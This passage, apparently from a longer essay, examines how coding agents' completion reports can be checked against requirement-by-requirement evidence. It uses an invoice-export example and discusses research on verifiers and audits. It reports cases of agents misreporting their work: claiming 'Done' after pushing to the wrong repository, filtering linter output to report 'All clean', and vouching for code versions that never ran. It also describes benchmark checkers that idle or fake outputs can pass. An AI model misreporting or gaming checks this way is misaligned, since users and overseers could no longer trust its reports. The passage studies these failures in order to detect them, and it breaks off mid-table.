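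Bernstein, a tool for managing coding agents, uses a weak rule for verification. It counts a finished task as verified if the agent ran tests, quality gates ran, or the tool checked for signs of completion. The rule is meant only to alert an operator when too many tasks (by default, more than 30%) finish with no verification at all. If it were used to set the overall status of the invoice export, the status would be "verified" as soon as the agent had run some tests.

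### The finished example

Suppose the agent finishes the invoice export and writes an ordinary completion report:

> The CSV export is done. Users can download their invoices with the new Export button, and the file includes all filtered rows with ISO dates. Only users with export permission can use it. The export streams its data, so performance stays good for large customers, and existing API responses are unchanged. All 214 tests pass.

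Most of this is true. With the same work behind it, the table looks like this:

| Clause | Status | Evidence | Locator | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Button on both pages | Partly met | Browser test found the button on the list page; the archive page has none | Tool call 58 | 8c1e5d2 |
| R2. All filtered rows | Met | Filter matched 130 invoices over six pages; the file has 130 rows | Tool call 59 | 8c1e5d2 |
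| R3. ISO dates | Met | Test read all three date columns and found only ISO dates | Tool call 60 | 8c1e5d2 |
| R4. No export without permission | Met | Server refused a direct request from a user without permission | Tool call 61 | 8c1e5d2 |
| R5. 50,000 rows in under 10 seconds | Not checked | Largest export tried: 1,200 rows in 0.3 seconds | Tool call 62 | 8c1e5d2 |
| R6. API responses unchanged | Met | Saved responses match before and after the work | Tool calls 9 and 63 | b07d3aa and 8c1e5d2 |

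Overall status: incomplete. R1 is partly met and R5 is not checked.

Changes that serve no clause: a new major version of the date library, in `package.json`.

The first gap is the archive page. The agent mentions "the new Export button" without saying where it is, so a reader would have to remember the original request to notice that anything was missing. None of the 214 passing tests checks for a button on the archive page.

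The second gap is the large export, where the agent wrote "performance stays good" in place of a number. An export of 1,200 rows in 0.3 seconds would have felt instant, but at the same rate 50,000 rows would take 12.5 seconds, which is over the limit. The real time could be longer or shorter, so R5 is "not checked" rather than "not met". It isn't "blocked" either, because the agent could have generated 50,000 test invoices. R5 would be "blocked" if the only suitable database had been one the agent couldn't open.

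The prose report omits the library upgrade. The upgrade may affect dates elsewhere in the application, so the user has a reason to look at it before accepting the work.

### How existing versions differ

Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes a Salesforce team that uses something close to the full procedure to build a mobile application designer with coding agents. The workflow starts with a specification that lists the required behaviour, success criteria, assumptions and open questions. The success criteria become tests, which must fail for the expected reason before the agent writes the code. This excludes tests that would pass whatever the agent built.

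A Compliance Matrix then maps each success criterion to the code and tests that support it. Pandey adds it because a passing test suite doesn't show that every requirement has a test, which is how the archive button was overlooked in the invoice example. Several reviewing agents examine the result, and a judge agent makes the final decision. The judge can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse, so a persuasive argument can't make up for missing evidence.

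The team tried the workflow on a small control for properties linked to a data field. The agents answered most of their questions from the repository and asked a person only whether the whole value or just the linked part should disappear when a user removes the link. The answer contradicted the draft specification, so the workflow changed the success criteria and tests before implementation continued.

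Pandey reports six commits, more than 4,500 passing tests and compliance evidence for every criterion. This is the company's own account, mainly of one feature, and it includes no comparison with work done without the matrix and no count of defects found later. Pandey also doesn't say how many of the passing tests concern the new control, so the total is hard to interpret.

Published skills take much less work to adopt, but they differ in what they count as covered. mwillbanks's skill has separate columns for implementation evidence, validation evidence, and remaining gaps, and forbids marking a requirement covered without concrete evidence. aiwg's *traceability-check* mostly follows references. If its index is unavailable, it searches the files for identifiers such as REQ-002. Its sample matrix counts a requirement as covered when the row names a code file and a test file, and has no column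 for whether the test passed.

The aiwg skill also reports code with no link to a requirement, which it calls "rogue code". Its sample report passes requirements coverage at 92%, above the 90% target, even though five requirements have no code. The report flags those five separately for action. A percentage target may suit a large project in progress, but in a completion report it would let the agent leave out the hardest clause.

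A skill is also only a set of instructions. The agent can ignore mwillbanks's instruction "Do not invent coverage". The same is largely true of the completion audit in Codex Goals. Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, explains that the agent must turn the objective into concrete deliverables and map each requirement to evidence before marking the goal complete. According to Willison, the feature works mainly through prompts that the harness inserts at the end of a turn. The agent therefore draws up the checklist after doing the work, unless the user has already written the requirements into the goal. The system in *TraceDev* (2026) instead uses a separate validator agent to maintain links between requirements, designs and code throughout development.

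Plannotator's format is lighter, with six fields for the whole task: the request, the exact revision, the changes, the validation, open questions and risks, and the effect on documentation. Six lines are enough for a small bug fix, where a full table would be excessive. The format also handles unchecked work well, and one of its examples lists a migration rehearsal as not run because the staging database was unavailable. But it has a single field for the request instead of a row for each clause, so in the invoice example, an agent that had forgotten the archive page could fill in all six fields without noticing.

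*Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) notes that AI-generated code usually lacks explicit links to requirements. Schlathölter (2026), in *ReqToCode*, proposes putting these links in the program itself by generating a named code element for every requirement in the project's requirements database. Developers and agents cite these elements in the code and tests. If somebody withdraws a requirement, the build first produces warnings wherever the code cites its element. Once the element is removed, any code that still cites it fails to build.

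This check doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, but the mechanism Schlathölter describes only breaks the build when code cites a requirement that doesn't exist. He acknowledges in his section on limitations that if a developer implements a requirement and cites nothing, the system cannot detect the omission. This contradicts his statement elsewhere that code without a valid reference fails to build, whatever its origin. He has a working implementation for Java, C and C++, which he uses in developing the tool itself, but he reports no trial on anyone else's project.

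In the invoice example, ReqToCode's coverage analysis would show that no test cites R5, unless the agent had added the citation to the 1,200-row test. It would miss the gap in R1, because the list page and its test both cite that requirement. The application would build without errors even though the archive page has no button. Schlathölter acknowledges that the method guarantees only that a reference is present, not that the code is correct or complete.

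## What must evidence show before a requirement counts as met?

Evidence shows that an agent met a clause only if the evidence would have looked different had the agent not met it. In practice, the evidence has to be about the thing the user asked for, apply to the version the agent hands over, and cover everything the clause demands. Many false reports cite a real test or log that doesn't satisfy one of these conditions.

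In the invoice example, the agent marked R2 (all filtered rows, not only the visible page) as met because the filter matched 130 invoices across six pages and the file had 130 rows. That is fairly good evidence, but it leaves more doubt than the table suggests.

### A definition of sufficient evidence

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, give a precise definition. They study evaluations in which AI agents buy and sell in a simulated hotel market, and ask what a platform must store so that an auditor can check a reported result later. The stored evidence E is sufficient for a claim c exactly when the following holds for every pair of complete executions τ₁ and τ₂:

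φ_E(τ₁) = φ_E(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)

Here φ_E(τ) is the evidence that execution τ leaves behind, and c(τ) is the true value of the claim for that execution. For a clause that is either met or not, the evidence is sufficient only if any two executions with the same evidence both meet the clause or both fail it. One pair with the same evidence but different outcomes is enough to show that the evidence is insufficient.

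Suppose the application shows 25 invoices per page and the agent tests R2 with only 20. The test exports them, counts 20 rows and passes. It would pass whether the code fetched every matching invoice or copied only the visible page. Only the first behavior meets R2, so the test is insufficient however often the agent runs it. With 130 invoices, the faulty code would produce 25 rows and the test would fail.

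The 130-row test can also pass when the export is wrong. An export might fetch the six pages one at a time, sorted by date. If several invoices share a date, the database may order them differently on each request, so that one invoice appears twice and another is missing, but the file still has 130 rows. Comparing the invoice numbers in the file with those of the invoices that match the filter would expose the fault with very little extra work.

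Whether evidence is sufficient depends on the claim. The 20-invoice test is insufficient for R2, but it can show that a small export works. Zhu and Chang compared how many of 12 claims in their simulated market could be settled with different kinds of record. Outcome scores, transcripts with outcomes, and generic signed receipts each settled none. For example, a transcript shows the offers and replies but not how much the buyer privately valued the room, so nobody can calculate the buyer's gain from it.

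Their own format settles all 12 claims, but they designed it around them and have tried it only in this one market. Still, no later analysis can recover a distinction that the record never captured. Even a signed log of a 20-invoice test shows nothing about the second page. When the necessary evidence is missing, Zhu and Chang therefore require the verifier to reject the claim or abstain rather than rely on the reported figure. In the invoice table, the equivalent is "not checked".

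Taken literally, the definition is too strict for most software. An export that stops after 1,000 rows would pass any test with 130 rows, and no finite set of tests rules out every such limit. Someone has to decide which alternative executions are realistic enough to matter. For R2, the most likely fault, an export of only the visible page, is named in the clause, so evidence that can't expose it is clearly inadequate.

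### What each kind of evidence can show

A diff shows which lines of the program changed. For R2, it can show that the export query uses the filter and sets no row limit, such as the 1,000-row limit that the test would miss. It doesn't show that the button runs this code. In one of the SWE-chat sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh and search again to see all the serious findings. But the page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default never applied.

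Reading code is also an unreliable way to tell whether a whole program works. Wang and colleagues had a model read the source code of 50 agents, without running it, and score each out of 100. Excluding the weakest builder, the agents that scored zero when run on unseen cases averaged 44.2 in this review, and the others averaged 45.8. But the review used a general rubric for entire programs. Checking a diff for a row limit is a much narrower task, and a reader is more likely to get it right.

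A test result shows that particular inputs produced the expected behaviour on a particular version. Readers can learn little about those inputs from the test's name. In another SWE-chat session, the task required the same database indexes (structures that speed up searches) on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests that compared indexes passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But the code returned before creating the indexes if the table already had a composite key, and the tests didn't cover that case.

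A command log shows which commands ran and what they returned. In the invoice example, the harness's record of tool call 59 shows that the export produced 130 rows at that moment, but not what the export does after a later edit. A log can also mislead if the agent keeps only part of the output. One agent ran a linter, a program that checks code for errors and style problems, and reported "All clean" after filtering the output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." That line showed only that the check had run. A later check found a formatting error and showed that the linter can print the same summary alongside error messages.

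Reading the delivered state comes closest to what the user will experience. A verifier can start the version the agent handed over, set a filter, press the button and open the exported file. It then needs a list of the expected invoices that doesn't come from the agent's export query. If the list came from that query and the query missed every archived invoice, both the list and the file would omit them and the comparison would pass. The delivered state also reveals little about how the system behaved before the work. To check R6, which requires existing API responses to stay unchanged, the verifier needs responses saved before the work began.

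A screenshot shows what the interface displayed at one moment. For R2, it might show a message that the export succeeded, or the first 25 rows of the open file. Neither shows whether row 26 exists. For R1, a screenshot of each page with its button is good evidence that the buttons are there, though not that they work.

### Attested and asserted evidence

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for agents that operate graphical interfaces, where much of the evidence consists of screenshots. The paper separates attested evidence, which comes from observing the state of the task, from asserted evidence, which records what the agent intended or claimed. A file read, a database query or a screenshot taken after an action can be attested evidence. The agent's completion message is asserted evidence, as is a screenshot taken before the action, because the screenshot shows only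 what the agent was about to do.

The verifier can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but can't mark a requirement as met on that evidence alone. The harness labels evidence as asserted or attested according to the read it executed, and it rejects any finding that cites a read that never happened. In the invoice example, "the file includes all filtered rows" is asserted, while a row count taken from the file is attested. An attested observation may still be insufficient, as the duplicated invoice shows.

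VeriCUA also separates persistent evidence, such as files and database records, from volatile evidence, such as the current screen. Edited text that is visible on the screen may not have been saved, and reading the file shows whether it was. In one test, an agent that had to record one video recorded three. Two other automated judges accepted the run, but the phone's media store showed the extra clips. Stored state isn't always the better source. In a desktop task, the preview image showed that some text was at the top when it should have been centred.

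When the verifier has access to the machine, it needs only one persistent, attested confirmation to mark a requirement as met, but two refutations from separate checks to mark it as unmet. Anything unsettled stays unknown. Requiring more evidence for "unmet" makes sense when that evidence is that something is missing, because a search that finds no file may have covered the wrong folder. But it also makes "met" easier to reach than "unmet", so a confirmation that addresses only part of a requirement could get the whole requirement marked as met.

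### How a verdict follows from the evidence

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal scheme, in which six language-model roles propose, run and review checks. An ordinary program then computes every verdict, so no model can issue a pass directly.

One model first turns the task into obligations, each of which has three parts:

- a condition that somebody can check
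- a minimum basis, which is "record" if the execution record may settle the condition and "world" if only the delivered state may
- a severity, which is "must" if the task makes acceptance depend on the condition and "should" if it does not

For R2, the condition could be that every invoice matching the filter appears exactly once in the file and no other invoice appears. Its basis would be "world" and its severity "must". A condition that the rows keep their on-screen order would be a "should" at most, since the user never asked for it.

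The model that writes the obligations for the finished task receives only the request and basic information about the starting files, not the agent's report, execution record or work. This stops the agent from redefining the task as whatever it managed to do, such as making the provided tests pass.

Another model then looks for two kinds of counterexample to the list. In the first, every condition holds but the task is not done, so a condition is missing. Looking for this kind is much like looking for a misleading pair under Zhu and Chang's definition. If the only condition for R2 were a matching row count, for example, the file with the duplicated invoice would be a counterexample. In the second kind, the task is done but a condition fails, so the list is too strict. This would happen if the list made row order a "must".

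The execution record cannot establish whether an obligation whose basis is "world" has been met. Tool call 59 shows 130 rows, but the agent may have changed the query afterwards. A failed export in the record is also inconclusive, because the agent may have fixed the fault later. The record is the right evidence for a condition about what happened during the work, such as "the agent saved the API responses before its first edit".

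Each check ends in one of four ways. The condition holds, the check refutes it, the check is unavailable in the captured environment, or the check itself fails, for instance by crashing. The program then applies these rules:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Refuted | A conclusive check shows that a "must" condition is false |
| Verified | Every condition holds |
| Partial | Every condition that the verifier could check holds, but at least one check is unavailable |
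| Unverified | Anything else, including a check that crashed |

If a "should" condition is false, the program treats it as an unavailable check, so the verdict can be at best partial. The verdict on the whole task is unverified if all the supporting evidence comes from the execution record, even when every condition holds. If at least some of the evidence comes from the delivered state but part of the evidence is limited, the verdict is "supported", one step below verified.

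Evidence is limited if it proves something narrower than the condition and relies on stated assumptions to cover the rest. A test with 130 invoices is limited evidence for R2, because the verifier must assume that the export has no higher row limit and that it handles other filters the same way. Careful reading of the code is also limited evidence. The verifier may use either only when a stronger check is unavailable, and neither can refute a condition. Stating the assumptions is useful even without the rest of the scheme, because a user with 50,000 invoices can see that the assumption about row limits matters.

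"Partial" in this scheme differs from "partly met" in the invoice table. The missing button on the archive page would make the whole task refuted, because R1 requires a button on both pages. The untimed export in R5 would make the task partial if everything else held and the verifier couldn't run 50,000 rows to time the export itself.

Under these rules, the invoice table can't be marked "verified" from its tool calls alone. VeriCUA is more lenient and accepts screenshots and other recorded observations as attested evidence when it has only a recording to work from. For an ordinary completion report, the right standard probably depends on where the result is. If the harness shows that a test ran on the final commit, with no later edits, rerunning it may add little for a clause about the code. A database, a deployed service or somebody else's repository can differ from what the commit suggests,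 so the verifier has to check it directly.

### Right object, right version, right scope

In the SWE-chat session with the 225 passing tests, the user had asked the agent to update a pull request (a proposed set of changes for others to review and merge). The agent merged the changes, passed the tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the main repository, and the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository.

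The user noticed the problem because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent pushed again under the expected branch name, which changed nothing, then found the fork and pushed there. It then confirmed that the pull request pointed to the right commit and that the conflicts were gone. It should have checked this before first reporting "Done". The 225 tests could not show that the code had reached the pull request, because they would have passed wherever the agent pushed it.

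Another agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but it listed an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. In a similar case, an agent reported that its fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed.

A third agent rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool, and tested whether it would start. The test used a mock client in place of OpenCode's real services and finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin "should start normally", but it hung as soon as the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that an honest report would say the plugin started with the mock client and that startup in OpenCode remains to be checked. In the table, the requirement would be marked "not checked",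 with that wording as a note.

Wang and colleagues compared coding agents' final reports with the delivered files and found version mismatches. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the program it had built to repair code repositories produced the required output in both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Records contradicted six reports on newly built agents. In four of them, the coding agent vouched for code, or a path through it, that had never run in its final form.

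In another of their cases, GPT-5.5 described improvements to input handling and file writing that it had made in the fourth round of development. But the evaluation had selected the higher-scoring version from the third round, in which the file was identical to the one the agent had started with, so the user would not have received the improvements.

These cases suggest three conditions that evidence has to meet before a clause counts as met:

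- Right object: the evidence concerns the page, repository or service that the clause names. The push to the main repository fails this condition.
- Right version: the evidence comes from the version the agent hands over, or from one that is identical in every relevant respect. The health check and GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier runs fail it.
- Right scope: the check covers the inputs, circumstances and behaviour that the clause demands. The mock client fails it, and so does the one-page export test.

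A program can often check the first two easily by comparing the commit in the table with the commit at the head of the pull request, or a digest of the tested file with a digest of the delivered one. Scope is harder to check because somebody has to understand both the clause and the test. Comparing commit hashes won't show that the test had only 20 invoices.

Scope also seems to cause more trouble than object or version. Among the admitted claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 13 credited work or results to the wrong object and 12 to the wrong version, far fewer than the claims that overlooked a condition or took an intermediate step as proof. Their categories only roughly match the three conditions, since Yang and colleagues count the misdirected push as incomplete work. Their collection also probably misses some version errors that no user noticed. Still, a table that records versions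 perfectly could leave most of these errors in place.

### Evidence standards can also be too strict

A verifier can also err by demanding evidence that a claim doesn't need. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a tool to find false or unsupported claims in agents' reports. In one case, an agent reported that `npm install` had generated `package-lock.json`. The command installs a JavaScript project's dependencies and normally writes their exact versions to that file. The records showed that the file was absent beforehand and the installation succeeded in the same folder.

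FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file existed. The researchers accepted it in their own annotation, as did a simpler detector, since creating the file is a normal effect of the command. The record does leave a gap, because an npm setting can stop the file from being created. Deciding whether to count that possibility takes the same judgment about realistic alternatives as the 1,000-row limit. If the clause is "the project has a lock file", the agent should look for the file, which takes a second. The inference is good enough when the file is a detail in a longer account.

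Some checkers require one particular piece of evidence even when other evidence would suffice. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe a task that required version 1.36.8 of a software package. The agent solved the task correctly, but part of its execution record was corrupted, and the surviving output did not show the version number. The verifier treated this absence as proof that the agent had used the wrong version. When a stronger model took over the checking, it correctly concluded that the missing line proved nothing and that successful use of the installed package could also establish the version.

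VeriCUA guards against this by separating requirements from the places where evidence might be found. If a user asks an agent to save a note, the requirement is that the note persists with the right text. The verifier may find that the application stores notes in a certain folder and look there first, but a note saved elsewhere can still meet the requirement. The same applies to the planned evidence for R2 in the invoice table. If the agent compares invoice numbers instead of counting rows, it departs from the plan but produces better evidence.

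Too strict a standard can also remove true information from a report. One SWE-chat agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had added only the supporting import. Yang and colleagues recommend correcting the claim for that place and keeping the rest, because withdrawing the whole statement would hide the six tooltips the agent did add.

They suggest deciding how thoroughly to check a claim by looking at the decision that depends on it. One report gave a wrong count, but its comparison of two directories was still usable. The claim that a fix was "already on that PR" was more dangerous, because someone could have relied on a merged change that didn't contain the fix. Wrongly reporting R2 as met would also be dangerous, because an invoice missing from the file could also go missing from the customer's accounts.

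## What about requirements that no single piece of evidence can prove?

Prohibitions, performance targets and judgments of quality fit badly into a requirement-to-evidence table because no single test result or log can settle them. An agent can report honestly on a prohibition by stating what it searched, on a performance target by giving the number of runs, and on a judgment of quality by giving the criteria or naming the person who decides. The table also omits any requirement that nobody wrote down, so the agent can meet every listed requirement and the user may still be unable to do what they wanted.

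### Prohibitions

R6 in the invoice example forbids any change to the API's existing responses. A single changed response would prove that the agent broke this rule, but finding one unchanged is very weak evidence that the agent followed it. The agent marked R6 as met because the saved responses matched before and after the work, but it didn't say how many it had saved. If the API has 44 endpoints (addresses that other programs can call) and the agent compared responses from only five, responses from any of the other 39 could have changed.

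*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a rule for judging claims that every action complied with a policy. One authenticated exception contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao gives the invented example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao narrows the claim to emails with attachments sent in March under one version of the policy, and compares the logs of the agent, the server that grants permissions and the mail gateway. The gateway delivered one email that has no approval in the permission server's log, which contradicts the claim if that log is complete. For another email, the permission server's log for that hour was lost, so nobody can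 tell whether a person approved it.

For R6, the rule requires the agent to take its list of endpoints from the application, not from memory. An accurate row might read "41 of 44 endpoints match; the three payment endpoints were not compared", with the status "not checked". Even 44 matches would cover only the requests the agent tried, so the agent should also search the diff for changes to anything the API code depends on. In the invoice example, that search would find the new version of the date library, and the agent could then compare responses with unusual dates.

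Some prohibitions concern the agent's conduct, such as "do not contact customers", and the delivered files may contain nothing to check them against. The agent's own log isn't enough. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites Zhao's result that a record written only by the audited party can't establish that nothing is missing from it. Signing the log protects its entries but doesn't reveal an email the agent never logged. The verifier needs a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the mail gateway's, though that record still misses any message sent by another route.

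An agent can also obey a prohibition by doing nothing. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the official checker for 146 airline and banking tasks in tau2-bench, the customer-service simulation. In 24 of them, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison. In 23 of those, the checker tested nothing else, so the idle agent got full marks. A prohibition therefore also needs a clause stating what the agent should do, such as explaining to the customer why a booking can't be changed.

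### Performance and reliability

R5 requires an export of 50,000 rows to take less than 10 seconds. One six-second export shows that the code can meet the limit, but not how often it will.

Suppose each export misses the limit with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n exports without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that n clean runs leave open at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

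(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for larger n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Runs without a miss | Highest miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

An export that misses the limit one time in ten would still pass 30 runs in a row about 4% of the time. Ruling out a 1% miss rate with similar confidence takes 300 clean runs, or at most 50 minutes if each export stays under 10 seconds. Ruling out a 0.1% miss rate could take more than eight hours.

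Repeating a check two or three times is common, but it catches only the most unreliable checks. Zhang and colleagues ran the checks for their SWE-bench tasks (bug fixes in real code repositories) three times and excluded two tasks whose verdicts changed. A check that gives the wrong result 10% of the time would still give three correct results in a row about 73% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the test runs resemble real use. If the agent exports the same 50,000 invoices 300 times on an idle server, the database may keep them in memory after the first run, making all 300 runs unusually easy. The row should give the number of runs, how the data varied between them and the slowest time. A slowest time of 3 seconds is more reassuring than one of 9.8 seconds, although the rule of three gives the same result for both.

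No number of runs can prove that an export will never take 10 seconds. Somebody has to choose a tolerance before the work starts, for example that at most one export in 100 may miss the limit. About 300 clean runs would then justify "met" at 95% confidence. After only 30 clean runs, the row should be marked "not checked", with a note that the miss rate could still be as high as 10%.

### Judgments of quality

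If the user also wants the new code to be readable and in the house style, the table can list criteria for this, such as a naming convention and a maximum function length, or name a person to decide whether the code qualifies.

Separate criteria are quick to check and give similar answers each time, but checking them leaves out the overall judgment. A function can satisfy every rule in the style guide and still be hard to follow. A good function may also break a rule for a sensible reason. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of the second problem. It reports a test of Sauron, a verifier that marks separate criteria as met or unmet, against human labels for 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks.

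Sauron disagreed with the human labels on only 65 criteria, and in 48 of those cases it applied the criterion more strictly than the annotators did. In 34 cases, it marked a criterion unmet because of its literal wording or a single subclause, while the annotators considered the criterion satisfied overall. In the other 14, it counted an action as breaking a criterion about undesirable behaviour and the annotators did not. All but three of the 65 disagreements were about how to interpret the criterion rather than what the evidence showed. The annotators judged one criterion at a time, so the study doesn't measure how much of a work's overall quality the criteria missed.

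A named person can weigh the work as a whole and allow harmless exceptions, but the decision takes longer, another reviewer might disagree, and a later reader can't easily reproduce it. Criteria probably work well for house style, since a linter can check much of it, but readability is better judged by a person.

The agent shouldn't decide by itself that the readability requirement is met. Until a reviewer has read the code, the row should be marked "not checked", with the reviewer's name and the code that most needs review, such as the longest new function. After the review, the row can include the reviewer's decision and the commit it applies to.

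### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking that a product meets its specification, from validation, which means checking that it meets the user's needs. A requirement-to-evidence table is mostly a tool for verification. Suppose the user wanted the invoice export so that an accountant could load it into a bookkeeping program that requires semicolons between fields, but the agent used commas. The agent could meet all six clauses, with excellent evidence, and the accountant still couldn't load the file.

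General rules from the same field can fill some of these gaps. In Veritas, Zhang and colleagues' system, a coding agent writes a verifier for a task before anyone attempts it, and can search a library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking. In one tau2-bench task, a customer with silver membership books a basic-economy flight and asks to use her full free baggage allowance, but the task doesn't specify how many bags that is. Without the library, Claude Code looked through existing basic-economy bookings, found no bags, and wrote a verifier that required zero bags. With Veritas's additions, it found a rule about silver members in economy, inferred an allowance of one bag, and wrote a verifier that accepted the correct booking.

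Removing the library lowered the verifiers' agreement with the official verdicts on tau2-bench from 0.787 to 0.472, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This drop is much larger than the 0.04 to 0.08 differences Zhang and colleagues saw between repeated runs. But the library's airline rules come from other tasks in the same benchmark, and its banking rules are the titles of the benchmark's policy documents. A general library would probably fit a user's project less well than this one fits the benchmark.

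It also wouldn't contain the accountant's semicolon requirement. To discover that, the agent has to ask what the export is for, or the user has to try it. If the agent infers a requirement, it can add a row marked as inferred, with the source, so that the user can reject it. The table can also have a row for the purpose, such as "the accountant can load the file", which stays "not checked" until somebody loads one.

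### When the evidence can't decide

A checking system needs a rule for requirements that its evidence can't settle. In Veritas, the agent that writes the verifier receives a list of the evidence that will be available later, such as the final files or the messages. The agent may only write checks for what that evidence can show, and must declare the other requirements unchecked instead of inventing a test.

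One task asked for the positions of an unnamed feature in six protein sequences. Qwen Code and Gemini CLI, two ordinary coding tools, each wrote a verifier that accepted only one exact answer. Both answers were wrong, so both verifiers rejected the reference solution. Veritas's verifiers accepted it. They checked the format and whether each position held a cysteine, the amino acid found at every labelled position in the training examples.

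But they would also have accepted almost any other selection of cysteines. The trial didn't expose this because every wrong solution had a missing or damaged answer file. Skipping a requirement avoids false rejections but lets wrong work through, and a bare "pass" doesn't show the user which requirements the verifier skipped.

Other systems return "unknown". *Auditable Agents* (2026) allows three outcomes for each rule: comply, violate, or undecidable from the record. It shows that leaving one required field out of a log format can make a whole class of rules undecidable, however many events the log contains. For example, if a log of sent emails has no recipient field, nobody can use it to check that the agent wrote only to the client.

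An "unknown" often has to become a yes or a no later. *SAGE* (Khoury, Lin and Mishra, 2026) splits each turn of a customer-service conversation into small checks that may abstain. The recommended version, which makes no paid model calls, decides 81–91% of these checks. In the main results, an undecided turn counts as acceptable. Sauron instead marks a criterion unmet if its budget runs out before it reaches a verdict.

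| Rule for an undecided clause | Cost in false acceptance | Cost in false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Skip it or count it as met | Every such clause that is really unmet gets through | None |
| Report it as unknown | None while it stays open | None, but somebody has to do another check |
| Count it as not met | None | Every such clause that is really met counts as a failure |

If a yes or no is unavoidable, the better default depends on the probability q that an undecided clause holds. Let A be the loss from accepting an unmet clause and R the loss from rejecting a met one. The expected loss is (1 − q)A if the clause is counted as met and qR if it is counted as not met, so "not met" is better when q is below A/(A + R). If a slow export is nine times as bad as unnecessary rework, "not met" is better unless the clause has at least a 90% chance of holding.

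An agent writing a completion report rarely needs to guess whether an undecided clause was met, because the user can read "not checked" and ask for a test. Training requires a score, though, and counting undecided clauses as met would reward an agent for leaving no evidence. Counting them as not met would penalise good work that the verifier couldn't confirm, but that error seems more acceptable because the agent can avoid the penalty by producing better evidence.

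A cautious or lenient default also doesn't determine how a verifier judges the clauses it treats as checkable. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, even though their instructions were to skip anything they couldn't check.

### Does the table favour what is easy to measure?

Critics can object that splitting a task into clauses directs attention to whatever has a test. An agent can satisfy a row-count clause within minutes, but there is no obvious point at which a text becomes readable enough. A measurable substitute may then replace the real aim. Zhang and colleagues found such substitutes in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate checking program for each task. One program searches the script of a survival analysis for five text patterns and passes a solution whose survival times are random numbers. Another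 compares five totals and gives full marks even when every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer".

A single overall judgment isn't clearly more accurate than a set of small checks. Khoury and colleagues compared their small checks with language models that gave each turn one rating, using human verdicts as the standard. The best of these models agreed with people more closely than the checks did, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms) of 0.904 against 0.825. Nearly all of the gap came from cases where the customer supplied a detail and the agent never recorded it. A program can establish that the detail is missing, but the annotators called this a failure in only 1 of 30 cases. Without these cases, the two methods were statistically tied.

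Khoury and colleagues can't tell whether the annotators overlooked the missing details or saw them and didn't mind. If the annotators overlooked them, splitting the task caught real faults that people miss. If they didn't mind, the small checks measured something people don't care about, as the objection predicts.

A clause doesn't have to be measurable to get a row. If readability has a row and a named reviewer, the report stays incomplete until that person decides, even if every test passes. In an ordinary prose report, the agent can leave readability out and people may not notice. The benefit of adding a row depends on who writes the list of clauses, because an agent that drafts its own list can leave out readability or replace it with a limit on function length. The user should add the clauses that have no test before the work starts.

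## Does requiring the table make completion reports more truthful?

Requiring the table probably makes completion reports more truthful, but no experiment seems to have compared free-form reports with clause-by-clause ones on the same work. In the closest study, requiring a status and its evidence reduced false claims of success from 22.8% to 0.8%, though only on short tasks that had visibly failed. There is better evidence that tracking requirements during a task improves the work itself, which leaves the agent with fewer gaps to misreport.

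### How the table could help

In the invoice table, R1 needs a status, so an agent that left out the archive page has to admit the gap or state something untrue. A row marked "not checked" is easier to notice than a missing sentence. If the agent wrongly marks a row as met, a reader can at least look up the test and version listed there. The agent might also find that the button is missing while searching for evidence, and add it before reporting.

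Adding the button improves the work, while the other effects improve only the report. Both matter, because the number of false reports depends on two things:

share of tasks with a false "done" = share left incomplete × share of incomplete tasks that the agent reports as complete

The share left incomplete can be high even for a good agent. If a task has n clauses and the agent meets each with probability p, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability pⁿ. For 20 clauses and p = 0.95:

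0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An agent that always reports "done" is then wrong in 64% of tasks, although it meets 19 of the 20 clauses on average. To be right 95% of the time, it would have to meet each clause with a probability of about 99.7%. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.98 would cut false reports from 64% to 33% of tasks without any change in how the agent reports.

If each of twenty clauses independently has a 5% chance of being unmet, at least one is unmet in 64% of tasks. A table that marks every clause "met" is therefore false as often as a report that only says "done". The table is more truthful only if the agent recognises unmet clauses and marks them as unmet. If it does so for a share s of them, the chance that no row is falsely marked "met" is (1 − 0.05(1 − s))²⁰.

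| Share of unmet clauses the agent recognises and reports | Chance that no row is falsely marked as met |
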